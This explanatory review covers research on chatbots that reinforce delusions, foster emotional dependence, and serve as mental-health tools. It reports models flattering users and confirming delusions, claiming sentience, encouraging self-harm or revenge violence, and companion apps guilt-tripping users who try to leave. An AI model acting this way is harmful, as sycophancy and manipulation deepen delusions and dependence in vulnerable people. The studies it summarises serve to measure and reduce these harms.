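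*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) describes cases in which people often started with practical tasks and moved on to personal questions before the loop of delusion and agreement began. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that models also make things up, and an invented fact can support a false belief, just as agreement can. People with psychosis have long found personal messages in novels and films, but two Swedish researchers quoted by McGill University point out that, unlike chatbots, "books and films do not converse".

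Even a careful reasoner could be misled this way. Suppose someone gives an idea a 5% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. If they count each agreement as separate evidence, each one doubles the odds, and their estimate rises to 63% after five agreements and 98% after ten. The arithmetic is correct, but a sycophantic model would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, so its agreement should not have changed the estimate.

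Conversation history affects models differently. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with delusions. Some models adopted the worldview in the earlier dialogue, while others treated that dialogue as evidence to evaluate, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026). The safer models also used the relationship that had built up, admitting their earlier mistakes so that the user would not take a change of direction as a betrayal. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model did not, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* (2026). A short test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

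### Hua's simulated users

In August 2025 the researcher Tim Hua published a simulation of users whose delusions worsen with each message. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote nine characters, and xAI's Grok 4 played each one for 12 messages with each of eleven models. One character, Jessica, is a recently divorced data analyst who begins by asking about prime numbers in nature. A few messages later she believes primes are coordinates in higher dimensions. By the end she is selling her house to pay for her research, and her children are staging an intervention.

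Grok 4 also graded the replies. It scored pushback from 0 to 2. It scored confirmation of the delusion from 0 to 4, where 0 meant saying plainly that the belief was false and 4 meant urging the user on. It then gave scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria based on a therapy manual for psychosis, such as whether the model attended to the person's distress or to the details of the belief.

DeepSeek V3 did by far the worst. One character, convinced that he lived in a simulation, proposed to test this in a way that could have killed him, and DeepSeek encouraged him. It urged another character, who was planning a fatal sacrifice, to stay alive, but promised to guide him through "the real ascension" afterwards. GPT-4o pushed back about as little as DeepSeek on average, though it began to resist as the characters became self-destructive. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o, and Kimi K2 did not go along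 with the delusions at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro told characters they were not crazy almost 20% of the time.

Models sometimes opposed a plan without challenging the belief behind it. Gemini assured Jessica that it was with her "one hundred percent". When she brought up selling the house, it argued against the sale because her children lived there, and it later refused to script her video. Those objections might prevent the sale, but a person who still believes in the theory may soon make another plan.

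Kimi K2 pushed back most firmly of the models, but Hua noted that its blunt replies were not a good way to talk to someone with psychosis. A reply much like the dismissive one in the table above can therefore get a high pushback score.

The results also depend on how obviously unwell the simulated user is. Claude Sonnet 4 did well with Hua's characters but badly on Spiral-Bench, a similar test with a curious, over-eager user. Hua guessed that his characters' visible stress made the problem easier to recognise. A study by Yeung and colleagues, summarised in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), similarly found that models were more likely to reinforce delusions that the simulated user only hinted at.

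Hua is not a psychiatrist. He chose some characters because they brought out bad replies, so his scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would get such replies. Grok 4 played the users and also graded the answers. A later student project repeated the test with OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot models and again found that Kimi reinforced delusions least and that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. The project also added control characters with equally intense but realistic ambitions, such as starting a company. These controls matter because a model that discourages every ambitious person would also do well on a test of pushback.

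### How agreement affects judgement

Tests with simulated users cannot show whether agreement changes what people think, because a simulated user has no beliefs to change. Cheng and colleagues tested this with real people, but they studied everyday conflicts, not delusions.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and reported an endorsement rate of 47%. But that rate excludes replies that took no explicit side. A typical model took a side in only about 1,400 replies, so explicit endorsements made up roughly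 a tenth of all its replies to these statements.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma taken from Reddit and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

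| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. There, approval raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point.

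A warm, human-sounding tone made no significant difference to either measure. This supports the distinction between empathy and endorsement, because what changed people's judgement was being told they had acted well, however warmly the reply was worded. (Fine-tuning a model to be warmer is a different matter, since it can also make the model agree more.)

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They also rated the approving and disapproving models as equally objective. Users who cannot tell that a model is flattering them have no reason to discount its agreement.

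The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often read attempts at neutrality as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people more apologetic rather than approval making them more stubborn. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after one conversation, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether it stopped anyone from apologising. Still, this is the best experimental evidence that a model's agreement can make people surer of themselves, and the participants were not selected for mental health problems.

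### Chat logs from people who reported harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers found many of these cases through a support group, and journalists had already written about some of them. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

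The researchers drew up 28 codes for message content and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 logs included pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

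Starting a new chat normally clears the history, but some users carried the delusion from one conversation to the next. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

The paper reports sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures need caution because they include summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages. Therapists also reflect a client's words back, so these summaries may be empathy rather than flattery. The figures for grand significance and sentience are more informative because a therapist would have little reason to say such things.

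Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged violence, 33.3% and 17%. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and taking revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

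After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express romantic interest. Moore and colleagues say clearly that one cannot tell which from these correlations. Gemini's coding also matched the majority human label only 77.9% of the time in a check of 560 messages, and it was much less reliable for some codes than for others.

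The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how often chatbot use leads to delusions. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and such users may have received just as much flattery.

### Where the term "AI psychosis" came from

In November 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. By August 2025, when he returned to this hypothesis and called for research, he had received many emails from users, relatives and journalists describing such cases. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that spring for being too sycophantic, and the press was reporting cases of what it called "AI psychosis", in which people had come to believe that ChatGPT was sentient or was channelling spirits.

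People who use the term may be making any of four claims:

- Chatbots cause psychosis in people who would not otherwise have developed it.
- Chatbots trigger an episode in people who were already vulnerable, for example because of drug use or an earlier illness.
- Chatbots worsen a psychosis that has already begun.
- Chatbots merely appear in the content of delusions that would have formed anyway.

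Delusions have often featured the latest technology. A paper from 1919 described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. More recently, patients have reported that social media platforms were reading their thoughts, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026). A patient who talks about ChatGPT may simply be including a new technology in a delusion, as these patients did. But in the transcripts, the chatbots also wrote back and often agreed.

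### What the case reports support

The evidence is strongest for the claim that chatbots can worsen an existing psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drug use had brought on the episode, but in excerpts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice.

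*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about his mission. Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis and started treatment when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, so the chatbot use that worried his parents cannot explain how the illness began. It may have made the illness worse, but psychosis often makes people withdraw, and that could be why he spent his evenings this way.

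Reports of chatbots triggering an episode usually involve several possible triggers at once. Psychiatrists in San Francisco described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered but relapsed three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily, any of which could have contributed. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over thousands of messages that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever, cold symptoms, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. Doctors have to rule out a physical illness in a child with those symptoms before blaming a chatbot.

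Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, saw 12 patients in 2025 whose psychosis followed obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, such as mental illness, substance use or infection. In *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* (2025), from the newsletter Slow Boring, he said "A.I. isn't causing psychosis," but he thought it was making the illness more severe.

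No case report can show that a chatbot caused psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot. More than 60% of the members of the Human Line Project, a support group, had no history of mental illness. This figure doesn't establish causation, because nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and vulnerability often goes unnoticed until then. The members also chose to join because they blamed a chatbot.

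In one case, a chatbot may have contributed to psychosis by giving bad information rather than by agreeing with a delusion. A 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and the resulting poisoning gave him paranoia and hallucinations.

Medical records could give a broader picture. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That count includes mental health problems other than delusions. It misses anyone whose psychiatrist never asked about chatbots, and the notes do not establish that chatbots harmed the patients it includes.

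Counts of articles and cases can also make the evidence look larger than it is. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, but six were conceptual and the seventh was a test with simulated users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) numbers its cases, but case 21 is an expert commentary and case 22 is a review of other studies. To test whether chatbots trigger psychosis, researchers would need to record the risk factors and chatbot use of a large group of people before any of them became ill, follow them over time, and compare heavy users with similar light users.

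### Objections to the label

"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists object to the name. Many reported cases seem to involve delusions without the other signs of psychosis, so Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis. Sakata objects because the label "AI psychosis" suggests that the chatbot caused the illness.

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, keep the term only as a description, without proposing a new syndrome or claiming that chatbots cause psychosis. They want a name for cases that differ from older delusions about technology in that the system responds to the person and can reinforce the theme of the delusion. This use is reasonable among specialists, but a patient or parent who hears "AI psychosis" will probably take it as a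 diagnosis with a known cause. A doctor who did the same in a case like that of the feverish 13-year-old might stop looking for other causes too soon.

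## Emotional dependence on a chatbot

People are more willing to go back to a chatbot that approves of what they have done, as Cheng and colleagues found. Going back is not a problem in itself, since people also return to good doctors and good friends. It becomes emotional dependence when it serves emotional needs, is hard to cut back, and displaces other support or impairs daily life. Several other things look similar:

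- Frequent use is only a matter of how many hours or messages a person spends on the chatbot.
- A habit is something a person does with little thought when a familiar cue comes up, such as opening an app in bed. It need not meet any emotional need.
- Attachment is a bond that makes a person miss someone or something when it is gone.
- Reasonable reliance means using a chatbot for something it does well enough, while keeping other sources of help and being able to stop.

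People can easily form a habit without becoming emotionally dependent. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion, though few people would consider a word-game habit emotional dependence.

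### Three test cases

A man might talk to a chatbot every evening while he waits six months for therapy. If he still sees his friends, goes to work and plans to take the first appointment he is offered, his heavy reliance on the chatbot is reasonable because it fills a gap that the health service left. It would stop being reasonable if he turned down the appointment because the chatbot was easier to talk to.

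Suppose a woman has stopped seeing her friends and spends her evenings with a companion chatbot. Of the three, she is the most likely to be dependent, but she meets the definition only if the chatbot displaced her friends. Depression could have made her withdraw before she started filling her evenings with the chatbot. It would help to know whether the withdrawal or the chatbot use came first, whether she has tried to cut down, and whether she sees more of her friends when she uses it less.

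The third person grieves when a company withdraws the model they have talked to for a year. Their grief is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show that they had given up other support or couldn't have stopped talking to it by choice. Dependence would be a better description if they had no one else to turn to, or still couldn't work weeks later.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers mostly measure dependence by asking people about it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, list the four questionnaires used in a large trial. The ADS-9 measures emotional dependence and was designed for relationships between people. The PCUS measures problematic use of ChatGPT. For both, the researchers average each person's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The other two questionnaires cover loneliness and contact with family and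 friends.

Averaging can give the same score to someone who craves the chatbot but lives normally and someone with moderate difficulties of every kind. *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an analysis of online forums that found three types of addiction, each needing a different approach to recovery. A single score would not distinguish these types. A questionnaire about social contact can show that the woman in the second example sees less of her friends, but not why. All four also depend on people noticing their own behaviour and being willing to report it.

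Another difficulty is that participants in the trial first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any dependence that formed in the first few days counted as part of their starting level.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab ran this trial with OpenAI and described it in full in a separate 2025 paper. They gave each participant a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person both a format and a type of topic. The formats were text, a voice with a distant, professional manner, and a voice with a more engaging one. Participants were asked to discuss personal topics such as a treasured memory, impersonal topics such as saving money, or whatever they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

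Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers assigned. Participants chose other things themselves, such as how long they talked, and differences linked to those choices may have other causes. The table separates results about assigned conditions from results about participants' choices.

| Comparison | Result | Based on random assignment? |
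|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice, at equal time spent | Partly |
| Personal or open-ended topics | More loneliness but less dependence and problematic use with personal topics, at equal time spent | Partly |
| Everyone, start and end | Less lonely, but socialising less | No, because everyone used ChatGPT |
| More or less time spent | Lonelier, less social contact, more dependence and problematic use with more time | No, because participants chose how long to talk |

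The first two results are only partly based on random assignment because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned format could itself have changed. If an engaging voice makes people talk for twice as long, and the extra talking makes them dependent, then comparing only people who talked for equally long would hide that effect. The trial may have this problem, since engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most. It is therefore weak evidence that voice is safer than text. Its results do count against the idea that a warmer voice always makes things worse, because among people with high dependence scores after week one, scores fell more with the engaging voice than with text.

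The link with time spent is consistent with the worry about dependence, but people who were already struggling may have talked to ChatGPT more. Most participants used it for little more than the required five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of requiring someone to use a chatbot for hours.

A later paper, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examines whether trial participants said they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues, a question they answered at the start and end. Among people assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended topics, and negligible with impersonal topics. Because topics were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that talking about personal matters changed people's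 stated preferences.

The paper's title calls this dependence, which overstates the finding. The preferences of people assigned personal topics shifted most towards AI, yet these people scored lower on dependence than those who could talk about anything, at least after adjusting for time. Someone can come to like confiding in a chatbot without finding it hard to stop. The researchers also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people later do.

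### ChatGPT's heaviest users

Phang and colleagues also studied people using ChatGPT in their own lives. They ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and dependence on the model for emotional support. No person read the conversations. The study focused on spoken conversations and compared a random sample of users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day.

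Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most set off any given classifier rarely or never. The top tenth set it off regularly, and a small number of people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the signs mostly stayed level or declined among power users, but they increased for a minority.

In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, so heavy use is a poor measure of emotional use. Classifiers found more emotional signs in the conversations of people who did call it a friend, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting real emotional use. The classifiers could not detect whether someone had stopped seeing friends or sleeping, and the researchers did not know what else was happening in users' lives.

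### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

A better way to test whether a model's behaviour creates attachment is to change only that behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They varied the strength of its relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing emotion, claiming to have had experiences or taking a personal interest in the user.

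As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second list, a steering vector, that pushes the activations towards relationship-seeking replies:

a′ = a + λv

Here a is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is at its warmest and at −1 it is cold and formal. A dose is easier to set in small steps than an instruction in the prompt, and harder for a participant to override by asking the model to behave differently.

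In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal topics or UK politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political topics |
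|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The topic seems to have affected reliance about three times as much as the model's manner did. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice. A debate about government policy offers few chances to do either.

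In the first session, people found a relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging than a relationship-avoiding one, but by the twentieth it was only 4 points more engaging. People also felt less understood as the month went on. Yet they became sadder when conversations ended, and relationship-seeking models made this sadness greater and its rise steeper. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between "liking" and "wanting", which psychologists also see in addiction. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to that loss.

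Attachment and the wish for more AI companionship peaked at around λ = 0.5, while a model at full strength put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to the cold end of the scale.

Because people may not report attachment accurately, the researchers let participants choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The 44% who did reported much more sadness about parting than those who declined. But on average, participants did not say goodbye to relationship-seeking models significantly more often than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Politeness or a wish for closure may explain some of those farewells.

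Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signals of "dependency formation", meaning that their wanting rose while their liking fell. They estimate that one more person will follow this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. Someone who became a little sadder about parting from the model and liked it a little less would count, even if they could stop easily and saw their friends as much as before, so these figures are not rates of dependence.

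A month with a relationship-seeking model made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The model improved people's mood straight after a chat by about 2.5 points more than a relationship-avoiding model did, but this advantage shrank with repeated chats. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because discussing politics helped people rather than because discussing emotional topics harmed them. In a non-randomised comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once, only the political group looked better off.

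### Whether loneliness comes first

Lonely and distressed people may use chatbots more. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress*, reports that users of social chatbots are more distressed than non-users, but this does not show whether the distress or the chatbot use came first. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", which suggests that the lack of people came before the chatbot. The same study also found that people became dependent after telling a companion about their problems and receiving support, so the same person can turn to a chatbot out of loneliness and then become dependent on it.

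In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and also came to use it more for companionship. Heavier use at the second survey was correlated with less time spent with other people in person, which was correlated with lower well-being.

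The effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and this accounted for a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. The paper presents this as support for the idea that chatbots displace human company. However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year might have turned to Character.AI as a result, and the data would look the same. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and they may have fared differently.

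*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who engaged with AI companions to similar users who did not, to try to account for existing differences, and compared how each group's posts changed. Companion users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts afterwards, but they also expressed more emotion and focused more on other people. Matching can only account for differences that show up in the data. For example, an unmentioned breakup could lead someone both to try a companion and to write about being lonely.

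A trial can avoid this problem by randomly assigning lonely and less lonely people to each group. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a trial by Li and colleagues in which texting a random human peer every day reduced loneliness over time and worked better than talking to a highly supportive chatbot. Earlier research had found immediate benefits from brief chatbot conversations, according to a summary of the trial reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The relief that people describe may therefore be real but not make them less lonely over time. The man on the waiting list might still reasonably want that relief at two in the morning, when he can't text a stranger.

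### How design could produce dependence

A chatbot is available when friends are asleep, at work or tired of hearing about the same problem. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience with a chatbot makes talking to people seem harder by comparison, so the user gradually stops trying to do it. This is plausible, and it could happen even with an assistant that wasn't designed as a companion. But neither the ChatGPT trial nor the one by Kirk and colleagues randomly varied when people could use the chatbot, so neither tested whether constant availability has this effect.

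Memory could strengthen the bond, because a chatbot that remembers a user's sister or last week's job interview seems to know them. Shi and colleagues want regulators to limit how much chatbots remember between emotional conversations, but the evidence for such a limit is weak so far. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed when the model had access to their earlier chats, and they saw it as slightly more like a friend, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. The trial's four weeks of short conversations may have been too little for memory to matter. Warmth may also have some of the same effect as memory, since relationship-seeking models seemed more personalised even to people whose model had no access to earlier chats.

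There is better experimental evidence that expressions of affection influence attachment, because Kirk and colleagues varied them and attachment changed. Some companions also appear to need the user. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said that her companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, it turned the conversation to its own needs. The study found that such requests could make users feel responsible for the companion's well-being, which gives them a reason to come back even when the companion gives them little comfort.

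Some products also discourage people from leaving. In an audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, five of six major companion apps answered goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as guilt trips or descriptions of physically holding the user back. These messages made people stay significantly longer. A person who is trying to cut down has to get past such a message every time, although staying for a few more minutes is not itself dependence. Cold farewells can upset people too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

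Companies can encourage emotional dependence without intending to. Developers often train models on preferences that people give after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model is most appealing. Training a model to improve users' mood and sense of closeness could have the same weakness if those scores were collected right after a chat.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company temporarily brought the old model back for paying customers. It ended outside developers' access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

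Many users reacted as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Others felt betrayed and angrily addressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by his first name. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English from just after the switch, including one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

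Some complaints were much more ordinary, such as one English-speaking user's comment in the same collection that the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that attachment explains the backlash better than a rational judgement about lost abilities, but comments like this one show that at least some people were making that judgement. The same hashtag may cover both people who want a familiar tool back and people who have lost their only confidant.

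The protests also raise a safety problem, however many of the users were dependent. People who become attached to a model may fight to keep it even when the company has good reason to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned of this. Giving users notice and time to say goodbye might reduce their distress, but a long farewell would also keep them talking to a model that the company considers unsafe.

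Posts written in the first days after the change cannot show how many of these users were dependent. To find out, researchers would need to know how the users had been living before it and whether, a month later, they were seeing friends, using another chatbot or still unable to cope.

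## What trials and lawsuits show about benefit and harm

Suppose a woman with depression starts using a chatbot and feels much better two months later. The chatbot may have helped her. But depression often eases without treatment, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so her next few weeks would probably have been better anyway. If she had got worse, it would be just as hard to tell whether the chatbot was to blame. What a study can establish depends mostly on how it deals with this problem:

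- A case report or a lawsuit describes one person closely. It can show what a chatbot wrote and suggest how that did harm, but not how often this happens or how the person would have fared otherwise.
- A survey taken at a single time can show how common a problem is and what tends to accompany it, but not which came first.
- A study that follows people over time can show the order of events but cannot rule out other causes.
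- A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot, is the best way to find out whether the chatbot itself made a difference.

A trial with no comparison group cannot separate a chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery, however many people take part. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a mental health chatbot between May and September 2025, in what they describe as a feasibility pilot. Two of the four authors worked for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash. The study can show whether people will use such a chatbot, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of any improvement the chatbot caused.

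### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot since 2019. They trained it on dialogues between therapists and patients that experts had based on CBT. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report the team's randomised trial in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. The team recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and screened them for depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it.

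Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with generalised anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Among users at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. All three groups improved significantly more than people on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks.

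The percentages compare Therabot users with themselves at the start, so they include recovery that would have happened anyway. The waiting-list group gives an idea of how much. According to the trial's published abstract, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen after eight weeks by about 7.9 points with Therabot and about 4.2 points on the waiting list. The best estimate of Therabot's effect is therefore the difference, about 3.7 points, which is a little under half of its users' improvement.

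Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial did not assign anyone to a therapist, so it could not test this. Jacobson was comparing Therabot's users with patients in other studies, who may have been more severely ill or had different reasons for taking part. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet and may put off looking for other help, while people with the app get daily prompts and expect to improve.

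To show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one or the other and decide beforehand how much worse the chatbot could do and still count as equivalent. Suppose they allowed two points on the depression questionnaire, and the results were compatible with the chatbot being anywhere from one point better to four points worse. The trial would have found no significant difference, but it would not have shown equivalence. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

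Staff supervised Therabot during the trial, so the results can't show how the participants would have done without that supervision. The staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At the same rates, a service with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 safety interventions and 12,000 corrections over a similar period. Michael Heinz, the first author, said that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

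### Trials with stronger comparisons

Woebot Health compared two versions of its own product that differed mainly in whether a language model wrote some of the text. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 81 adults to the generative version and 79 to the scripted one for two weeks in autumn 2023. Both groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with Woebot. People confirmed the generative version's summary of what was troubling them 98% of the time, against 69% for the scripted version.

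The trial was exploratory and too small to establish differences between the groups. It did not report whether anyone's depression or anxiety improved, so it provides no evidence that either version works as a treatment. It mainly examined safety. Staff reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis or broke the other preset rules. They found four undesirable replies, including one that told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

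This safety record applies to a tightly restricted system. The company excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. A classifier checked every free-text message and blocked any that suggested an intent to cause harm from reaching the language model. The model therefore had little chance to fail in a crisis. Every author worked for Woebot Health. The model, text-davinci-003, was already dated when the paper came out.

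*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial from Limbic, a British company whose app Limbic Care teaches CBT exercises through conversation. In the trial, 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression got either the app or a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises. Over six weeks, app users opened their materials 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on them. Their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook users' did.

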